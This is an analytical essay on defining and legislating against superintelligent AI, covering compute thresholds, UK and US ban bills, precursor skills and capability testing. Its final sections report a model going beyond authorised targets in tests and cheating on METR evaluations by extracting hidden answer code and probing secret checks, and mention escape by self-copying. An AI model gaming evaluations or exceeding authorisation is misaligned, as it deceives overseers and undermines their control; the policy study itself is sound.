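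A high threshold affects few people. MIRI cites an estimate that, as of 2025, about 30 models had taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A graduate student or a small company would never come near that number by accident. To reach even 10²², the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft, a hobbyist would have to run half a million dollars' worth of chips for a week.

In an influential 2024 defence of compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute was the best available measure for identifying general-purpose models that might deserve oversight. It tracks risk to some extent, they wrote, and is easy to measure, hard to circumvent and open to outside checks. But they recommended it only as an initial filter. Models above the threshold should be examined more closely, and the results should determine which precautions the developer must take.

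The EU, California and New York use compute more or less as Heim and Koessler recommended, as a filter, but the two treaty drafts go further and use it to ban models. A developer whose harmless model is caught by a filter has to write reports and run tests, while a ban would keep everyone from using that model.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts this loss because it thinks allowing a dangerous system could be fatal. It argues that the limit should be low because nobody knows how much training would produce such a system. Its limit of 10²⁴ is below the level at which it expects danger with 2025 methods, which leaves a margin for better ones. This is a good argument for readers who share the team's view of the risk, but those who think catastrophe is unlikely would see only the loss of the models.

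The team also points to arms-control treaties that set numerical limits, including the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Numbers do prevent disputes over the meaning of words, as the team argues, but governments can still disagree about measurements. The United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding 150 kilotons based on uncertain seismic readings, and the treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two agreed on better verification methods. Rival states might likewise accept a limit of 10²⁴ and then argue about what happened inside a particular data centre.

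### The case against compute

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds as governments were using them would probably fail to reduce risk. She thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and was changing too quickly, and noted that small models often outperformed much larger ones from a few years before. She recommended thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk. Aguirre supports a compute cap but concedes much of this, calling compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

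GPT-5 is an example of the problem Hooker described. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. A limit set between the two totals would have banned GPT-4.5 but permitted GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was stronger on most tests. OpenAI had apparently found that it could gain more, for the same money, by giving a smaller model extra training in reasoning.

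Over several years, the most capable models have generally been among those that took the most compute, and one reversal does not show that compute has stopped mattering. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had used up the easy gains from reasoning training. A compute limit can therefore slow the whole field, even if the less capable of two models sometimes took more compute. That may be enough for a treaty, whose purpose is to hold back progress everywhere, but it is less satisfactory in a criminal trial, where the defendant may have built the less dangerous of two models.

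### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

A threshold also weakens with time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team uses a historical estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that g is about 3. Some later estimates are higher, so the table also gives the result for 6.

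| Years from now | Operations needed if g = 3 | Operations needed if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

A system that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, and that Sanders and Casar's pause would cover, could therefore take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, which is below even the 10²⁴ limit in the MIRI draft. At the faster rate, it would take about 5 × 10²² in three years and could fall below the MIRI limit in about 15 months.

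The average also hides sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator that lowered its threshold by the same proportion every year would be unprepared for another such jump.

Every proposal for a compute limit therefore has to specify who can change the number and how fast. Miotti's draft states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, so it requires a yearly review. The MIRI draft's emergency procedure is the fastest. Sanders and Casar would let the secretary of the new department adjust the number annually. S. 2938 is the slowest because, according to Congress Docket, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. If g is 3, a year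 of delay in Congress would make the threshold three times too high.

To keep catching the same capabilities, the MIRI draft would have to lower its training compute threshold each year and also shrink the largest cluster that people can own without monitoring. If g is 3, the cluster limit would fall from 16 H100s to less than one after three years. After four years it would be about a fifth of an H100, which by MIRI's comparison is roughly as powerful as an ordinary home computer. MIRI's technical team doubts that anyone could monitor home computers and thinks it would be wrong to try.

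This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods. The restriction is probably the most controversial part of the draft, because it applies to ideas as well as machines, and the team itself says such restrictions are normally a bad idea. But the argument for it is hard to refute, because a compute limit without a research limit would work for only a few years unless the government is willing to inspect ever smaller computers.

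Drift might be slower under a ban than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from methods that help large models far more than small ones, and that small models had progressed much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If a treaty kept everyone below 10²⁴, developers would gain less from these methods, and a fixed limit might last longer. But relying on this would be risky, because researchers who could not build larger models would have a strong reason to look for methods that work on small ones.

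### Compute used after training

Most of the thresholds count computation used for training but not for inference. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a shift toward inference could undermine regulation by training compute, depending on how developers use the extra computation. If they use it internally, for example to have a model attempt thousands of problems and then train it on its best solutions, a broad definition of training can include it. If they use it after release to serve paying customers, a training threshold doesn't count it.

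Aguirre's second cap limits how fast a system may run to 10²⁰ operations per second, the full speed of about 100,000 H100s. A bill in the previous US Congress, available from GovInfo, used the same number for the computing capacity of a "covered data center". But one data centre may serve a million unrelated customers, while Aguirre wants to limit a single AI system made of connected parts.

Aguirre's cap on operations per second is high. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token, so producing 100 tokens per second, much faster than a person can write, takes 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per second. A million copies working together would use about a seventh of the cap. Aguirre's case against general agents depends partly on their speed and number, so a lower cap would fit his argument better. But it might also cover large chat services, unless the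 law defined when many copies count as one system.

The MIRI draft does not limit how much anyone may run an existing model. It says that controls on inference would be more invasive, so training has to stop before it produces a model that is dangerous to run. A limit on training would not prevent people from running a dangerous model that already exists.

### Which models each threshold would catch

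Companies now rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have estimated many of the totals. The following figures combine the MIRI team's list with published model sizes and Epoch's estimates.

| Threshold | Examples of models above it |
|---|---|
| 10²³ | GPT-3 (2020), about 3 × 10²³ |
| 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10²⁴; DeepSeek-R1, 4 × 10²⁴; OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (2023), about 2 × 10²⁵; Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 4 × 10²⁵ |
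| 10²⁶ | xAI's Grok 4 (2025), about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 10²⁷ | None when Aguirre proposed this cap in March 2025 |

The European threshold of 10²³ FLOP covers GPT-3, which converses poorly by current standards. This does little harm because crossing the threshold only triggers a duty to keep documents. The MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent anyone from training a new model on the scale of gpt-oss-120B, which people can download and run on their own hardware and which no one seriously claims is superintelligent. The draft is deliberately over-inclusive as a precaution.

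The US pause has the opposite problem, because its 10²⁵ threshold would not cover DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, although the MIRI Technical Governance Team described models trained at about that scale as near the frontier in 2025. The secretary could lower or raise the threshold, and developers would lobby every year to raise it.

### Which test systems compute can separate

The table below shows how a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations, with no exemptions, would apply to the six test systems if C contains a current frontier model and F's planner is about as large.

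| Test system | Training compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, protein predictor | About 2 × 10²⁰ if it resembles AlphaFold | Lawful |
| B, driverless taxi | Seldom published; probably well below a frontier model | Probably lawful |
| C, chat model | Above 10²⁵ | Banned |
| D, general agent | The same as C | Banned |
| E, narrow agents with a coordinator | Divided among several hundred models | Lawful if each model is below the limit |
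| F, planner behind a proof checker | Above 10²⁵ | Banned |

Training compute separates A from C well. *Keep the Future Human* notes that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the operations that GPT-4 did. The separation is partly luck, because a narrow system can also take a lot of compute to train. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations by its developer's count, so a strict ban would have made it illegal. The MIRI draft would let the international body exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An official would then have to decide whether ESM3 was narrow enough, so the law would again depend on a judgement about generality.

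C and D get the same result, as they would under any test based only on training. Adding the compute that D uses while it works would not separate them. If D processes 100 million tokens during a job lasting several days, its 70-billion-parameter model performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about one seventy-thousandth of a training run of 10²⁴ operations, and far smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of training compute.

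E falls below the limit because each agent can be small. Aguirre's accounting would count more of its compute, since he adds up the training compute of every model that contributes to an output. But 300 agents trained with 10²³ operations each total 3 × 10²⁵, only 3% of his cap.

F does worst, because a compute limit doesn't take its proofs into account. Its developer would have to ask for an exemption before training the planner, when there are no actions yet to prove safe. In the version of the draft from If Anyone Builds It, an exemption also needs a two-thirds vote of the agency's executive council, so a few governments could block F even if its engineers had done everything the supporters of guaranteed safety ask for.

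## Definitions by the power to overcome human authority

Training compute is at best indirect evidence that a system is dangerous. A legislature could instead define the banned class by the danger, as AI powerful enough to defeat the people meant to control it. A British bill and a US bill, both from September 2026, take this approach. A developer could not escape either definition by training more efficiently, because neither depends on how the system was built. The drawback is that a court must decide whether a system could overthrow a government before it has done so. Both bills therefore also restrict precursors, which are skills, resources or lines of research that lead toward the banned class.

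### The British definition

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Under clause 3 of the draft, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) system has to meet three conditions:

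1. It is an AI system, which clause 2 defines as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance.
2. It "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom".
3. It can do so because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities in their work. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

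After the introduction, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quoted a definition that matches the draft, except that "capabilities" has become "capability". This change makes no practical difference, because the singular normally includes the plural in British statutes.

Clause 3 avoids the argument over human-level performance. A court would need to determine what the system could do to four institutions, but it would not need a sample of skilled adults, a list of cognitive tasks or a way to average the scores.

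The five verbs differ greatly in strength. Only an extraordinary system could neutralise the army, whereas even a competent burglar can circumvent the police. Suppose a criminal gang writes ransomware that adapts to each network it enters, shuts down hospitals and evades investigators. Prosecutors could argue that it seriously damages national security because it can circumvent the police, although nobody would call it superintelligent. A judge would probably exclude such programs by relying on the words "serious damage", which the draft does not define.

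The word "because" also limits the definition. A narrow model that designed a lethal virus could do terrible damage, but the damage would come from the disease rather than from any ability to defeat the police. Clause 3 would probably not cover that model, and the draft treats it as a precursor instead.

Another oddity is that a system's legal status depends on how strong the authorities are. If the police improved their computer security, a banned system could become lawful without any change to its code, and the reverse could happen if they neglected it. The problem would be worse in a treaty, which clause 32 requires the Home Secretary to seek. A system able to overwhelm Iceland's police might not be able to overwhelm China's, so the parties would have to agree on whose authorities to use as the measure.

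### A tool in human hands

Clause 3 does not require a system to act by itself. The draft uses "independently" for precursor skills and "material autonomy" for automated research, so a judge could infer that Parliament deliberately left autonomy out of the main definition. The ban might then cover a hacking program that foreign agents operate by hand to disable police communications. It might also cover software that directs drones for the British army, since software able to defeat a comparable army could presumably defeat the British one. The Ministry of Defence would have no exemption, because clause 11 applies the prohibition to the Crown.

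Sobel seems to have meant something else. He told Parliament, in words close to those Pinsent Masons reports, that superintelligent AI would be "not a tool that we can leverage but an entity in its own right". His speech could matter in court because, since *Pepper v Hart* (1992), British judges may consult clear statements by a bill's promoter if the statute is ambiguous. But a defendant could not be sure that they would find clause 3 ambiguous.

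An earlier amendment by Sobel did refer to autonomy. It covered AI able to "autonomously compromise national security", evade human control and destabilise relations between countries, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. That wording comes closer to describing the general agents that most supporters of a ban worry about.

There is still a good reason to leave autonomy out of the definition. People planning a coup could use an obedient system capable of defeating the army, and a definition that required autonomy would allow them to keep it as long as a person approved each step. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the US bill, has warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". A legislature that shares his concern should deliberately cover both human misuse and rogue AI, then exempt the defence and security tools it wants to keep.

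### Proving what has not happened

If British prosecutors charged a company with operating an ASI system, they would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system could overcome one of the authorities. The best evidence would be that it had already done so, but by then the courts might no longer be able to try the case.

Other laws ban things, such as poisons, for what they could do. A toxicologist can show that a poison is lethal from its effects in small doses and from earlier deaths. No AI has yet overcome a state, and success on a small scale is weaker evidence that one could. A system that broke into one police force's network might fail against the intelligence services, or it might succeed because both had made the same mistake.

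ControlAI's draft avoids part of this difficulty because the development offences do not require that an ASI system ever exist. Clause 7 creates two of them:

- Intention: a person intentionally engages in activities designed to develop an ASI system, or to facilitate its development.
- Recklessness: a person engages in activities with reckless disregard to the risk of doing either.

A company's announcement that it planned to build superintelligence might not be enough to prove the first offence. The company would probably mean a system more intelligent than people, whereas clause 3 is about power over the authorities. Its executives could reply that they wanted a system that would do brilliant science and obey the law, and that they had never aimed to build anything able to subvert the police. The better a company's stated intentions, the harder it would be to prove that it was trying to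 build what the statute describes.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

The draft therefore gives prosecutors more concrete things to prove. It divides precursors into three kinds.

| Precursor | General test | Named in the draft | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | A measurable input that is essential to a process leading toward ASI | Compute, meaning the capacity of AI chips | Designated providers must register their customers and report their capacity |
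| Skill | A capability whose growth indicates "proximity to an ASI system" | Cyberattack, human manipulation, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology | Developers must take prescribed precautions against material improvements |
| Accelerant | A scientific or technological objective that would make ASI significantly more likely or feasible | Automated AI research and development | Intentional work toward it is an offence |

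The general tests are circular, because someone who cannot recognise an ASI system cannot judge what indicates proximity to one. But the Home Secretary must specify compute, the four skills and automated research, so a court would start from those. The circularity would cause trouble mainly if a minister added a new precursor and a company challenged the decision.

The draft's rules on compute are its mildest, providing for chips to be monitored but, unlike the MIRI treaty draft, setting no cap, so a company could lawfully own any number. Under the rules on accelerants, which are the harshest, anyone who intentionally works on automated AI research would face the same maximum penalties as someone who builds ASI: life imprisonment for an individual, and for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to order the destruction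 of the relevant weights, code and hardware, unless investigators needed to keep them.

The penalties relating to skills depend on the developer's purpose. A developer that ignores the prescribed precautions without a reasonable excuse commits an offence that carries a fine, but one that sets out to make a model materially better at one of the four skills commits a far more serious offence, because clause 7(2) treats that work as facilitating ASI. Prosecutors would need to prove only that the developer aimed to make the model better at hacking or manipulation, for example, which a training objective or an internal memo might show.

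The recklessness offence also relies on skills. Prosecutors must show a substantial risk that the defendant's activities could lead to ASI, and that the defendant failed to consider the risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. Under clause 8(2), the court presumes a substantial risk if the activities resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill such as hacking, so prosecutors can rely on that improvement instead of having to predict whether the work could lead to ASI. Breaching a related precaution is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

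But "material" has no definition in the clauses where it matters most. Clause 13 describes a material improvement as one that an expert would consider a "meaningful increase" in capacity, but applies this description only "for the purposes of this section". Clauses 7 and 8, which can send someone to prison for life, do not repeat it. (The draft also sets the fine for ignoring precautions by reference to clause 13(7), although the offence is in clause 13(9). Judges can correct obvious slips, but they are more cautious about it in criminal statutes.)

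The draft gives ministers a faster remedy than prosecution. Clause 29 lets the Home Secretary order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months if a precursor skill is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security. The Home Secretary can renew the order, and the developer need not have broken any law. When the risk is uncertain, such an order is more suitable than a criminal trial, because the minister needs only a reasonable belief about the risk and can withdraw the order if that belief proves wrong.

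### Security, persuasion and money

A security company might train a model to break into copies of hospital networks so that the hospitals can repair the weaknesses it finds. The hospitals have agreed, and nobody is harmed. On a literal reading, the company's engineers could still face life imprisonment, because the model has learned to gain access without permission, which is the first precursor skill, and the company meant to improve that skill. Clause 7(3) excludes the obvious defences that the work was intended to be beneficial, followed a voluntary code of practice or was part of research for another purpose.

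Clause 22 gives individuals a defence if they can show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who deliberately trained the model would fail the first condition.

The draft understandably allows no defence of good intentions. A company building superintelligence would almost certainly claim that it was trying to cure diseases, so such a defence would excuse the people the law is aimed at. The draft requires the burden of its precautions to be proportionate to the risk, and ministers must justify the precautions to Parliament. It also requires the government to create a self-reporting scheme for accidental results. These provisions do not protect deliberate security research from clause 7, but an exemption for licensed defensive work would, provided that the licence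 required researchers to keep the resulting model secure.

Persuasion research is less likely to be prohibited because the definition of manipulation is narrower. It covers the ability to make people do things that a reasonable person would foresee as causing serious harm, or as contrary to public safety, public health or national security. It excludes expression and other conduct that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. The definition would cover a model that was as good at persuading smokers to stop taking their heart medicine as at persuading them to quit smoking, but not one that could only persuade them to quit. Researchers often cannot tell which kind of model they have without testing both abilities, and it would be unethical to test whether a model can persuade real people to stop taking their medicine.

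The definition of financial skill is the broadest. It covers the ability to independently obtain or control money, credit or revenue-generating activity "sufficient to acquire infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". The draft sets no minimum amount, and £20 buys a month of many online services. An ordinary trading program might therefore qualify, and a bank that deliberately made it more profitable might be facilitating ASI. Parliament could solve most of this problem by adding a minimum sum to the definition.

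### The American bill

Sanders and Casar's bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, targets any system that meets either of two definitions. The first compares the system with human cognition, and the second concerns power over humanity. The sponsors changed their wording of both within three weeks. They announced the bill on 3 September with a one-page summary and a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). They unveiled it on 23 September with a second release, reproduced in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (Orlando Advocate). *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the definition in the bill's own text.

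| Document | Cognitive test | Power test |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Can overthrow human governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
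| Press release, 23 September | Exceeds human performance across "most domains" | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
| Bill, as described by Stan | Beats human performance in most domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The later wording narrowed the cognitive test from "a broad range" of domains to "most", which would exclude a system that met the test in only fifteen of forty domains. OpenAI's president had suggested that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If it did, it matched humans across a broad range of tasks, and the summary's wording would have banned it permanently. OpenAI could argue that the later wording did not cover Astra, because it required a system to exceed humans rather than match them.

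Dropping "undermining" improved the power test, because a program that spread false rumours about an election might undermine the government without being able to overthrow it. The words "plan and" also matter, because a narrow model that designed pathogens might give a terrorist the means to destroy humanity but could not plan and carry out the attack itself. Such a model would meet the test in the second press release but probably not the one in the bill.

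The sponsors treat overthrowing the federal government as a way of disempowering humanity, so it is unclear whether the ability to overthrow that government alone would be enough. If it would, the US test would depend on one country's defences, just as clause 3 depends on Britain's. If not, prosecutors would have to prove a capability against the whole world, which would be even harder.

The penalties add further uncertainty. The summary by Sanders and Casar applies them to anyone who tries to "violate or circumvent" the prohibitions. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. A company may normally redesign a product so that a ban no longer covers it. If that counts as circumvention, a developer could be penalized even for a system that falls outside the definition.

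### American precursors

As in Britain, the bill's precursors would probably matter more than its main definition. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these "superintelligence precursor characteristics": a system's capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The capacity to automate AI research is another, and Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams.

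These words cover far more than superintelligence unless the bill qualifies them. A poker program deceives humans when it bluffs, and almost any chat model can write a convincing lie on request. A thermostat that learns a household's routine slightly modifies its own functions. A chemistry tutor could give some uplift to a student with bad intentions.

Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign, while Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems that display these characteristics. The difference matters because a loose definition does little harm if an agency only uses it to decide what to examine. Casar's statement that the bill would "immediately halt" such capabilities supports Roll Call's account.

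The two countries' bills also treat precursors differently. The US bill bans systems that have a precursor characteristic, so a developer could break the law with a model that acquired it by accident. The British draft mainly covers the act of improving a system. Someone who only ran an existing model that was good at hacking would not commit a precursor offence, although a minister could order them to stop. The British approach is much less disruptive for companies with products already on sale, but it leaves in place any dangerous abilities those products have.

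### Autonomy and self-modification in S. 2938

An earlier US bill comes closer to describing a general agent. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), known as S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. It would set up a federal testing programme instead of a ban. As Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises it, the programme would assess the approach of superintelligence, meaning systems that:

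- can run for long periods without human direction;
- perform at least as well as people in most cognitive domains; and
- could potentially modify themselves to circumvent human control.

Because a system must meet all three elements, the definition excludes a poker program, a trading bot and a hacking tool that people operate by hand. The third element is much narrower than Roll Call's version of self-modification because it requires a system to change itself to escape its owner's control, which a thermostat does not do.

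The definition might be too narrow for a ban, because a system could escape human control without modifying itself, by copying itself to other computers or persuading its operators to leave it running. The word "potentially" could also make it too broad, because almost any agent that can write code could potentially alter some of its own software. Both problems are tolerable in Hawley's programme because its purpose is to collect evidence, but under a ban a prosecutor would have to resolve them for each defendant.

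### The case for and against the bills

Neither bill is likely to pass soon. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that private members' bills usually have little chance without government backing, and the British government has refused to back this one. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government does not consider a ban the "right approach" but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The US bill faces a Republican-controlled Congress and a president who opposes it.

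The British government had set out its position before Sobel's bill. Lloyd (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, accepted that superintelligence must be taken seriously but noted that a range of existing rules already apply to AI. Three weeks later, Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said the role of the AI Security Institute, a government body, was to build up evidence on the risks. This is a reasonable case for waiting if the evidence will be available before the systems become dangerous. But existing rules are not enough in the meantime. A law against hacking, for example, punishes people who break into a network but does little to stop a company from building a system that could break into every network.

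Sobel replies that the threat of losing control grows the longer governments delay international talks. He reports that more than 125 parliamentarians support binding regulation of the most powerful AI. He presents his bill partly as a way to force the government to confront the issue, which the bill can do without becoming law.

In the United States, some criticism comes from people who share the sponsors' fears. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable and verifiable agreement. Casar said some people, including in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work with the State Department on such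 an agreement, but the domestic pause would not depend on it.

The kind of agreement Steinhauser wants would need a definition that inspectors could check in another country, and the power to overcome human authority is poorly suited to this. No government would let foreign inspectors test a system against its own army and intelligence services, because the results would reveal their weaknesses. The sponsors would fall back on the precursors, some of which are easier to inspect. For example, inspectors could check a laboratory's records for automated AI research much more easily than they could check for the ability to deceive.

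### Verdicts on the six test systems

The table assumes that the US precursor ban works as Roll Call describes it.

| Test system | British definition of ASI | British precursor skills | US ban, including precursors | S. 2938 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, protein predictor | No | Unlikely, since a person does the designing | Possibly, if it helps design weapons | No |
| B, driverless taxi | No | Arguable, since it earns fares | Possibly, if it updates its own software | No |
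| C, chat model | Only if people could overcome an authority by using it | Probably | Probably | Not as sold, since it takes no actions |
| D, general agent | Only if it could overcome an authority | Yes | Probably | Yes, if it could also modify itself to escape control |
| E, narrow agents with a coordinator | As for D, if the whole counts as one system | Yes for some of the agents | Probably, if the whole counts as one system | As for D, if the whole counts as one system |
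| F, planner behind a proof checker | No, if its proofs rule out such harm | Probably, for the planner | Probably | Doubtful, if its proofs keep it under control |

Clause 3 permits many general agents. D could run a business for days, more skillfully than its owner, and still be unable to defeat the police. A legislature that fears only a takeover might welcome this. One that wants to keep general agents from becoming that powerful would have to rely on the precursor rules, which cover D because it can earn money and probably because it can break into computers.

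C and D are still hard to distinguish. C could explain how to disable police communications to a group of people able to follow the explanation, and so help to overcome an authority without taking any action itself. Clause 3 does not specify whether that capability belongs to C or to the people. S. 2938 distinguishes C from D most clearly because it requires autonomous operation.

Clause 3 is more favorable to F than a compute limit. If F's proofs are sound and its specification protects the authorities, the finished system cannot cause the damage that defines ASI, so the proof checker helps keep it outside the definition. The proof checker makes no difference under the US cognitive test, because F may exceed humans in most domains however safely it acts.

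Even in Britain, F's developer would have to build the planner before attaching the checker, and the planner alone might be an ASI system. A court deciding whether the developer was reckless must consider any extra precautions, but clause 8(4) excludes those, such as a proof checker, that are "designed to manage risks arising from, rather than to prevent" the development of ASI. The developer could therefore commit an offence by building the planner, even though the draft would allow anyone to operate the finished system.

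## Testing for capability

Convicting a developer of improving a precursor skill, or deciding whether a system could defeat the police, requires establishing what the system can do. The usual method is a capability test, in which evaluators give the system tasks to do and score the results. AI companies already rely on such tests to decide how closely to guard a new model. The tests would matter more under a statute, because a score could determine whether a product is lawful or whether someone goes to prison.

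### What a legal test has to do

A test that decides legal status should have four properties:

- Specified in advance: the kinds of task, the scoring rule and the pass mark are fixed before the system takes the test, so nobody can choose them to suit the result.
- Repeatable: two competent laboratories that test the same system reach the same verdict.
- Valid for the harm: a high score means that the system can do the dangerous thing, not just something that resembles it.
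- Able to show absence as well as presence: the developer of a harmless system has a way to prove that it is harmless.

Absence is the hardest to show. One success proves that a system can do a task, but failures prove much less. If a system has a probability p of succeeding at each attempt, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an agent six attempts at each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That is enough for METR's purpose of estimating overall skill from over a hundred tasks. But an agent that succeeds at a task 39% of the time has a 5% chance of failing all six attempts. Criminals can also try more often than evaluators. If an attack works once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who tries it six times will almost certainly see only failures, while a gang that tries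 it a thousand times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### "Exhibits" and "is capable of"

Sanders and Casar's US bill refers to systems that "exhibit" a banned capability or that someone could easily modify to do so, while the test in ControlAI's British draft is what a system has the "capabilities to" do. A system exhibits a capability when it uses it, so a log or a witness's testimony can prove that it did. Whether a system is capable of something depends on what it would do under conditions that may never have occurred.

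Elicitation, the effort to bring out a system's best performance, accounts for the difference. Let s(e) be the system's score under a set-up e, which includes the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. The system's capability is then its best score across the set E of all the set-ups that the law takes into account:

capability = max s(e), for e in E.

Evaluators can try only some of those set-ups, so their best score is a lower bound on the model's capability. For example, before METR runs its main test on a new model, it tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to skill. A less careful laboratory could test the same model, get a lower score and declare the model lawful.

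The law therefore has to define E. If E includes only the product as sold, a model that refuses to help with hacking will appear unable to hack, so evaluators often ask for a version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one.

A test of behaviour can also rank systems differently from a test of capability. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. A ban on systems that "exhibit" unauthorised attacks might therefore have covered Sol but not Astra, the more capable model. The result is good news about Astra's behaviour, but the evaluation did not measure what Astra could do if its operator authorised an attack.

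Suppose a law bans systems able to break into a well-defended computer network. The choice of verb would affect the six test systems as follows.

| Test system | Exhibits the capability | Is capable of it |
|---|---|---|
| A, protein predictor | No | No |
| B, driverless taxi | No | No |
| C, chat model | No, since it can only describe an attack | Probably, if E includes adding tools |
| D, general agent | Only if it has attacked a network, in a test or elsewhere | Probably |
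| E, narrow agents with a coordinator | Not in its ordinary work | Possibly, if evaluators test the whole and give the coordinator the goal |
| F, planner behind a proof checker | No | Probably, if E includes removing the checker; otherwise no |

A definition that uses "exhibits" is clear to apply, but it leaves D lawful until D attacks something. Using "is capable of" instead covers D from the start, but whether C and F are covered then depends on which changes evaluators may make.

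### Time horizons and GPT-5.6 Sol

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is METR's 50% time horizon. METR has skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a task takes a human expert, P(t) is the agent's estimated chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

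A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run unsupervised for two hours. It also does not mean that the agent can do every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A court applying S. 2938, the Senate bill that refers to systems able to run for long periods without human direction, should not treat a long time horizon as proof of that ability.

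In June 2026, METR tried to measure the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a reliable figure, because the result depended on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallowed. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret checks on its work.

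| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

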